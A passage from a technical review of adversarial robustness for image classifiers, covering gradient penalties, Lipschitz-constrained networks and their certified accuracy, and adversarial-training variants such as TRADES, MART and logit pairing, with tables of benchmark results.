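where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction fails worst. A few gradient steps find δ* approximately, so LLR has an inner search like adversarial training.

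LLR's advantage over adversarial training is that it needs fewer steps. When Qin and colleagues used just two steps of PGD for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network learned a jagged loss surface that defeated the short attack, but its accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. LLR penalises jagged surfaces, and training with two steps of it gave 44.50%, even without the μ term.

The table shows the results on a larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. All four methods used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn, and an image counts as robust only if all the attempts fail.

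| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training was slightly ahead of LLR under the untargeted attack, but LLR was ahead under the stronger one, which suggests that adversarial training itself had left some gradient masking. LLR's lead over TRADES is less secure, because the original published TRADES network, which had a different architecture, scored 52.58% under the same attack. LLR therefore roughly matched the best earlier result. Qin and colleagues also tested a published CURE network, which scored 37.57%, and their own version of CURE with softplus and a new learning-rate schedule, which scored 45.43%.

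On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two inner steps reached 47.00% robust and 72.70% clean accuracy, compared with 39.70% and 69.20% for adversarial training with 30 steps. On 128 specialised processors, LLR trained in 7 hours and adversarial training in 36. The accuracies come from 1,000 images and an untargeted attack, because the multi-targeted attack was too slow with 1,000 classes. At 16/255, LLR's robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Later penalties in this family, such as GradAlign, are mostly used to stabilise adversarial training.

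### A plain gradient penalty on ImageNet

After this work, a penalty on the gradient at the image alone seemed too simple to succeed. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that it could come close to adversarial training on a modern network. They minimised

0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The factor (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is therefore the first-order estimate of how much an attack can raise the loss. Adversarial training searches for that rise by running an attack, whereas this method calculates a linear prediction of it.

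Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started with a Swin Transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs, using double backpropagation. A Swin Transformer divides an image into small patches and compares patches within local windows. They took their adversarial baseline from a leading recipe that uses three steps of PGD, and tested everything with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
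|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time per batch. Each update took the equivalent of five passes through the network, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

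There is good evidence that the method's robustness is not due to gradient masking, the obvious concern with any small-gradient method. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and a fuller version of AutoAttack lowered it by 0.08. Adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct PGD, as expected without masking, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues relied on the variety of attacks in AutoAttack instead of designing an adaptive attack for their method, which would have been a stricter test.

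The smaller CIFAR-10 experiment is less impressive. At 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 42.05% for adversarial training, though the penalty's clean accuracy was eight points higher. That baseline was also weak, since the supervised adversarial training that Fan and colleagues ran on a similar network beat the penalty on both measures.

#### Why smooth activations matter

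Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success with Swin Transformers to the activation function, GELU, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU without the kink. To test this, they trained three versions of a ResNet-50 with the same settings, one with ReLU, one with GELU, and one with SiLU, another smooth function. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
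|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing the activation function raised robust accuracy by over 23 points with the gradient penalty but by less than two with adversarial training.

A penalty on the input gradient is easier to minimise when the network uses a smooth activation function. In a ReLU network, the gradient of each class score with respect to the input is constant within a region of inputs and jumps at the region's boundary. The optimiser lowers the penalty using second derivatives, which don't capture these jumps. A weight update meant to shrink the gradient can therefore move a boundary past the image and change the gradient abruptly. With a smooth activation, the gradient changes gradually, so the update has roughly the intended effect.

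The ReLU network failed to train properly, reaching a clean accuracy of only 16.94%, whereas network C learned a small gradient but still had a large risk. A weaker penalty might have let the ReLU network train better but protected it less. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training collapsed even in smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser lacked adaptive step sizes, so earlier failures may have had several causes. The claim does not extend to every form of the penalty. Finlay and Oberman used ReLU throughout and still obtained substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, perhaps because their finite difference spans some of ReLU's kinks.

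*Shortcut Invariance* (2025), a paper on stopping classifiers from relying on misleading cues, derives a curvature penalty that vanishes almost everywhere in ReLU networks, so the paper uses GELU instead.

An activation function can be too smooth for the best robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used a family of activation functions with an adjustable maximum second derivative. They trained CIFAR networks with three forms of adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robustness was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. From the functions' formulas, it is 0.25 for ordinary softplus and 0.5 for SiLU, so both are smoother than the best choice. They ran each setting only once. The best range could also differ for a gradient penalty, because training with the penalty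 differentiates through the activations a second time.

#### Gradients that follow edges

A robust network's input gradient looks like a faint drawing of the object, while an ordinary network's looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score and the strength of the edges in each image. It was −0.45 for ordinary training and +0.56 for both robust networks.

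To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness or only accompanies it, they trained a network to align its class-score gradients with the image's edges, without penalising the size of the gradients. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of the score for adversarial training, and 76.80% on clean images. Unlike the ordinary gradient penalty, this regulariser directly uses spatial information from the image.

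The result depends on which gradient is aligned and how. The network failed to train at all when the gradient of the loss was aligned. It did train when only the magnitudes of the class-score gradients were aligned, but it gained no robustness, because it learned gradients that followed the edges while flipping sign from pixel to pixel.

### Recent work on Jacobians

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the ℓ2 norm of the Jacobian's longest row instead of the sum of all its squared entries. To first order, this norm is the most that any one class score can change per unit of ℓ2 perturbation. It can be estimated from products of the Jacobian with vectors, without computing the full matrix. The penalty improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for a wide network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks were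 FGSM and PGD, and some earlier defences that withstood such attacks failed against stronger ones, which is a reason to wait for AutoAttack results.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises sensitivity in the directions that the network amplifies most. In tests on MNIST, the penalty improved robustness, but with standard optimiser settings it lowered clean accuracy by 1–2%. These results are weak evidence about performance on photographs, because MNIST is such an easy dataset.

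A Jacobian can also be too small. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) considers classifiers that are linear around each image, so that their scores are Jx + b. If J is zero, only the constants b can separate the classes, and weight decay keeps those constants small, so the margin between the best and second-best class is also small. Such a network has a smaller gradient but also a smaller gap in Finlay and Oberman's condition.

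### How far the gradient's prediction reaches

Linear predictions fail at smaller perturbations than most of these methods assume. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured this for seven widely used image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. They moved each image in random directions and recorded the distance at which the change in the features differed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. The median distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels per pixel, where a grey level is one step on the 0 to 255 scale. For six of the seven encoders, that is less than the error from storing the image in 8 bits. A full ℓ∞ perturbation at 4/255 changes each pixel value by four grey levels, at least 13 times the median distance for any of the encoders.

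The Jacobian's linear prediction failed at an even smaller distance in the direction of greatest sensitivity. For four of the encoders, the median distance at which it failed was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest step in the study. Where the prediction failed, the features moved less than predicted, so the linear estimate overestimates the effect in this direction.

In an ordinary network, the gradient at an image is a poor predictor of the effect of a perturbation of 4/255. A gradient penalty can work against perturbations of that size only if training also makes the network closer to linear, as it did in the Swin Transformer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss at each image. This averaged about a million after ordinary training, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 after adversarial training. The objective contained no curvature term,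 so the reduction came from penalising the gradient at many images in a network with smooth activations.

Moving away from the image along the path of an attack, the gradient and curvature rise faster in the network with the penalty than in the other robust network. Its average departure from linearity within the budget is also more than twice as large, which probably accounts for much of the remaining 4.5-point gap under AutoAttack.

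## What can be guaranteed by limiting how fast the output changes?

A gradient penalty controls a network's sensitivity at the training images, but the loss can still rise steeply a short distance away. A stricter approach limits the sensitivity everywhere, so that any change to the input moves the class scores by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. A small enough perturbation then provably cannot change the predicted label, regardless of the attack used to find it.

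The smallest such multiple is the network's Lipschitz constant. Let F(x) be the list of class scores for image x, before the network converts them to probabilities. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is usually impractical to find L exactly, but the proof also works with any number known to be at least as large.

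### From the constant to a guarantee

Let the margin M be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the correct class's score by a and some other class's score by b. The gap between the two scores shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. By the definition of L, a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖₂)², and under that limit |a| + |b| is largest when a and b are equal in size, which gives √2 · L‖δ‖₂. The correct class therefore stays ahead as long as

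‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) builds a training method on this result. The right-hand side is the image's certified radius. Once L is known, computing this radius takes one ordinary pass through the network.

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius is 1/√2, or about 0.71. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε · √3,072, or about 55.4ε, so the guarantee covers this attacker only up to ε = 0.71/55.4, which is about 3.3/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would require a margin of about 2.5. A direct ℓ∞ guarantee also exists, with radius M/(2L) and L measured in that norm, but the networks discussed below all use ℓ2.

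As with Finlay and Oberman's condition, rescaling the scores does not change the guarantee, because M and L change by the same factor. A large margin alone therefore does not guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. For the same image, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

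### Why multiplying the layers is not enough

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value and the most W can stretch any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. Ten layers with spectral norm 2 therefore give a limit of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a margin of 1 then certifies a radius of only 0.0007.

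The true constant may be far smaller than the computed limit, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Ten such layers in alternation have a true constant of 1, but the computed limit is 2^10 = 1,024.

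Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on a small network for 28 by 28 pixel images. After ordinary training, the computed limit was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while a standard attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) similarly concluded in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that the constant can support robust networks, but the usual ways of computing it have theoretical and practical limits.

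This suggests building networks whose computed limit is both small and close to the true one. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep. An orthogonal weight matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, preserves the length of every vector. If all the weight matrices are orthogonal, multiplying their norms therefore doesn't overestimate the norm of their product.

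### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned this idea into a training method. For each weight matrix they use the regulariser

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

which is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. (For a matrix with fewer rows than columns, the condition applies to the rows.) Minimising R fully after every update would be expensive, so training alternates two steps:

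1. An ordinary gradient step changes the weights to lower the classification loss.
2. A small correction moves each matrix towards orthogonality: W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values above 1. With the β of 0.0003 that Cisse and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, one correction lowers a singular value of 2 only to 1.9982, so the method relies on tens of thousands of small corrections. In their fully connected networks, where they corrected a random 30% of the rows at a time, the singular values ended up tightly clustered around 1.

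Convolutional layers need an adjustment because they slide a filter across the image and use each input value several times. A 3 by 3 filter uses a value up to nine times, which can triple the ℓ2 length of a change even if the filter's weight matrix is orthogonal. Parseval networks therefore divide the output by the square root of the number of uses, which is 3 for this filter. Residual networks also need an adjustment because they add a layer's output to its input, and the sum of two functions with constant 1 can have a constant of 2. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are learned and non-negative.

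Parseval training is a regulariser and gives no strict guarantee. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the regulariser as ensuring that each spectral norm is at most 1, but that would be true only if training drove R to zero. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = ½ the correction becomes a known algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix, which converges when repeated, but a few small steps only bring the matrix close to orthogonal.

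#### The reported results

Cisse and colleagues tested wide residual networks with FGSM. They reported perturbation size relative to the image, which the table converts to a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length. For a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, a 1% perturbation changes each pixel value by very roughly 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 2.2% | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 2.2% |
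|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| Ordinary, with FGSM examples | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| Parseval, with FGSM examples | 96.08% | 86.89% | 84.53% | 80.19% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

Parseval training slightly improved clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence, and raised accuracy under attack by 2 to 11 points. Training on FGSM examples gave more protection on CIFAR-10 at both sizes, though part of that advantage may come from overfitting to FGSM. The evidence for Parseval networks is also limited, because all of it comes from this one-step attack.

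Tsuzuku and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same type of network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small ℓ2 perturbations.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.2 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ2 budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.31% | 72.38% | 20.98% | 2.02% |
| Parseval | 98.30% | 71.35% | 17.92% | 0.94% |
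| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.38% | 86.90% | 55.11% | 17.69% |

Under the stronger attack, the Parseval network did slightly worse than one with plain weight decay.

#### Batch normalisation

Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this partly to batch normalisation, which both Parseval experiments used. At test time, a batch normalisation layer divides each feature by its standard deviation from training, then multiplies it by a learned factor. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the factor is 1, the layer multiplies every change in that feature by ten. Halving the weights of the layer before it also halves the standard deviation, so batch normalisation multiplies by twice as much. Constraining the weights therefore does not limit how much the two layers together amplify a change.

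The other cause they name is the lack of a margin between the class scores. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still have scores so close together that a tiny change reorders them.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Lipschitz-margin training puts the certified radius itself into the objective. The user chooses a radius c, and each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes the class scores for a batch of images.
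2. The program estimates an upper limit L from the layers, treating each convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one linear operation.
3. It adds √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class.
4. The optimiser lowers the usual classification loss on these altered scores.

The correct class has the highest altered score only if its margin exceeds √2 · c · L, which is the condition for a certified radius of c. Since L depends on the weights, the optimiser can satisfy the condition by widening the margin or by lowering L. This adds little computation, about as much as one extra image per batch, because the program updates its estimate of each layer's norm with a single step of power iteration. Power iteration applies a layer repeatedly to a vector until the vector settles on the direction that the layer stretches most.

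On the small network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The guarantee for a typical image was larger than the median perturbation that had fooled the ordinary network. The computed limit also tightened from 40 times the estimated true constant to 1.42 times. The radius was still modest in ℓ∞ terms, at 0.036. An earlier certification method that needed far more computation had guaranteed 0.1 for more than 94% of images with the same architecture.

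The results on larger networks were weaker. For the SVHN network, the median certified radius was just above 0.029, equivalent to a change of about 7 of the 255 steps in a single pixel value. Asking for a larger radius and changing the architecture raised the median above 0.08 but cut clean accuracy to 86%. If c is too large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same scores, which makes it completely stable but unable to tell images apart.

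### Layers that cannot exceed 1

Most later work builds the limit into the layers, which are then called 1-Lipschitz. The usual way is to let the optimiser adjust a matrix of free parameters and to calculate the weights from them with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For any square matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*, use the formula

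W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is a tall matrix of free parameters. This W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, like a mirror, so the length does not change. V can have fewer columns than rows, which saves computation.

Making each filter orthogonal does not make a convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. They then use the formula on each matrix. The transforms add computation to every layer.

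Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid both the formula and the convolutions. Their optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it at every step by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the result stays orthogonal apart from small approximation errors. At the end of each epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. To combine information from neighbouring positions, the network shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Hu and colleagues proved that, with wrap-around edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The shifts matter a great deal for accuracy, since without them clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. (The limit itself takes no account of where pixels are in the image.)

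The ReLU activation function never increases the difference between two inputs, but it erases differences between negative values, so signals shrink as they pass through many layers. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort pairs of values, and *LipNeXt* takes the absolute value of some channels. Transformers are harder to adapt because standard attention multiplies the input by itself and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

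### How much these networks can certify

An image counts towards certified accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and its certified radius is at least the budget. The table shows some of the best results from 2025 and 2026, with two older networks for comparison. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues. All budgets are in the ℓ2 norm, and "synthetic" means that training also used images from a generative model.

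| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10, AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, synthetic | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
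| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, synthetic | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet, synthetic | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, synthetic | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, BRONet, synthetic | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

These budgets are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, guarantees protection from an ℓ∞ attacker only up to 0.65/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. Even a budget of 108/255 guarantees less than 2/255. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained another network for an ℓ2 budget of 1 and certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. That budget is larger, but ImageNet images have far more pixels, so at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 it also guarantees less than 1/255 per pixel value.

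The loss in clean accuracy depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary wide network of Cisse and colleagues had 95.63%, about 11 points more than *LipNeXt* without synthetic data and 3 points more than *LipNeXt* with it. On ImageNet, the ordinary Swin Transformer tested by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had 84.19%. This is 27 points more than the *LipNeXt* model for a budget of 36/255 and 43 points more than the one for a budget of 1, which had 41.0%.

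Progress since 2021 has been steady, but the type of layer explains only a little of it. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same basic architecture, with the same loss and synthetic data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. A network that used a Lipschitz penalty instead of orthogonal layers reached 78.1%. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt*, with about two billion parameters, beat the best BRONet, with 86 million, by half a percentage point at 36/255, although *LipNeXt* used no synthetic images.

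#### Where the accuracy goes

A classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant and still be accurate. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 that predicts the same labels. But this shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the certified radii may still be tiny. Accuracy falls when the network is also trained to have wide margins using layers that cannot increase the distance between inputs.

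Lai and colleagues make this precise with a bound showing that a smaller L limits how well a network can fit arbitrary labels, and therefore how far training can reduce a loss that rewards wide margins. They propose a loss that puts less weight on images whose margins are already wide, leaving more capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100, this loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284. The trade-off also appears in the AOL network, which has the lowest clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks in the table but, without synthetic data, certifies the most images at 108/255.

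### A certificate and survival of an attack

A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within the radius, whereas surviving AutoAttack shows only that the attack found none. An image that survives AutoAttack but has no certificate could therefore still be vulnerable. It could also be robust, because the certificate assumes that the margin shrinks at the fastest rate L allows, and in most networks it shrinks more slowly.

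*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) measured both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for one family of 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was higher by up to 4.5 points at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, 9.6 at 72/255, 14.1 at 108/255 and 21.7 at 1. The true robust accuracy lies between the two measurements. It would therefore be unfair to rank a 1-Lipschitz network below an adversarially trained one by comparing the 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy with the other's accuracy under attack.

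A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is correct, since a network can be certifiably stable in labelling a cat as a dog. Certified accuracy does not count such images as successes, but the user of a deployed classifier sees only the label and the radius.

Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for large images, classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label. It works with any network, but Hu and colleagues note that each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network and has a small chance of being wrong, typically kept below 0.1%. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and takes one pass.

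### When the certificate itself is wrong

The proof assumes the true Lipschitz constant and exact arithmetic, but the program that issues certificates may have neither. Power iteration approaches a layer's norm from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Some formulas for orthogonal layers use a series that the program cuts short, and Lai and colleagues warn that such layers can have a constant above 1. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in a published certifier. It certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) also report that their tests for *Orthogonium*, a library of 1-Lipschitz layers, uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

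Rounding can invalidate a certificate even when the code is correct. Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, because the certified network ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can use this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate limit on how much rounding can change the scores for any input within the budget. This matters for the newest results because *LipNeXt* trains in a 16-bit number format to save time. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

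## Which penalties improve adversarial training itself?

The best Lipschitz certificates on CIFAR-10 cover less than 2/255 in ℓ∞ terms, so developers still rely on adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and much of the robustness a network shows on its training images does not carry over to new ones. Researchers have proposed several penalties to reduce these weaknesses while still generating attacks during training.

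### TRADES

An image can count against robust accuracy in two ways. The network may misclassify it from the start, or it may classify it correctly but change its answer under some perturbation within the budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of images in the first group the natural error and the share in the second the boundary error. No image is in both groups, so

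robust error = natural error + boundary error

Their method, TRADES, puts a weight β on the second part and minimises

natural error + β · boundary error

A small invented case shows what the weight does. Suppose that training could produce any of three classifiers:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sum, β = 0.2 | Sum, β = 1 | Sum, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
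| A | 5% | 60% | 95% | 35% | 17% | 65% | 125% |
| B | 15% | 32% | 85% | 53% | 21.4% | 47% | 79% |
| C | 35% | 20% | 65% | 45% | 39% | 55% | 75% |

With β = 0.2, A has the lowest sum, so training favours clean accuracy. With β = 1, the sum equals the robust error, so the most robust classifier, B, has the lowest sum. With β = 2, C has the lowest sum, although B is better on both measures.

Error counts cannot guide training directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace both with smooth losses. With two classes, let the sign of a score f(x) decide the label, and let y be +1 or −1. A perturbed image x′ gets a different label from x only if f(x) · f(x′) is zero or negative. Take a decreasing function φ that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or negative. The objective becomes the average of

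φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ of φ(β · f(x) · f(x′))

The second term is at least 1 for every image that an attacker can push across the boundary, so its average cannot be smaller than the boundary error. For many classes, the usual version is

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where f now gives the class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The theorem behind TRADES has β inside φ and transforms the natural-error term in a way that the algorithm leaves out. It motivates the objective but does not guarantee the result. The two losses are also on different scales from the error counts, so a β of 6 in practice does not mean that boundary errors count six times.

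PGD finds x′ by maximising the divergence. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are zero at the image itself. The correct label appears only in the first term, so the penalty can also use unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues varied β in TRADES for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031 (just under 8/255), and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On a wide network with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. TRADES also won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box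 contest with about 2,000 submissions.

### MART

TRADES penalises a change of prediction equally whether or not the original prediction was right. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, start from the observation that adversarial examples are only defined for images that the network classifies correctly. Their method, MART, gives images that the network gets wrong a larger penalty. It minimises

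BCE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives the correct class on the clean image. If that probability is 0.9, the divergence has a weight of 0.1. If it is 0.3, the weight is 0.7, seven times as large.

MART also moves the classification loss from the clean image to the perturbed one and adds a term for the strongest rival class:

BCE(f(x′), y) = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − highest probability of a wrong class)

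Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.5 on the perturbed image. The extra term is 0.69 if a single wrong class has the other 0.5, but only 0.06 if nine wrong classes share it equally. MART therefore penalises a single close competitor most heavily, which is the class an attacker would aim for. As a side effect, the network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident on clean images, even if its predictions change just as much under attack.

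### Adversarial logit pairing

Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed a similar penalty in 2018. Adversarial logit pairing compares the class scores, or logits, on a clean image with those on its perturbed copy:

L(x, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x + δ*))

Here f gives the logits, D is a squared distance and δ* is the perturbation that an attack finds during training. Kannan and colleagues claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with the 1.5% they found for ordinary adversarial training. They tested against targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong label and are easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

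Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the published code and pretrained network. The original evaluation ran PGD for 20 steps, and increasing this to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. They also wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen label for 98.6% of images. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

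Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but replied that their figures came from unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore does not directly refute the 27.9%. That figure is still hard to believe, because Qin and colleagues later measured only about 6% for adversarial training at this budget, though against the harder untargeted attack.

Plots of the loss around test images show why 20 steps of PGD were not enough. Logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to an image and made the loss surface there bumpier. PGD then needed more steps, but it eventually found an adversarial example. A network without any defence also had roughly 0% accuracy at 16/255, so the penalty had slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

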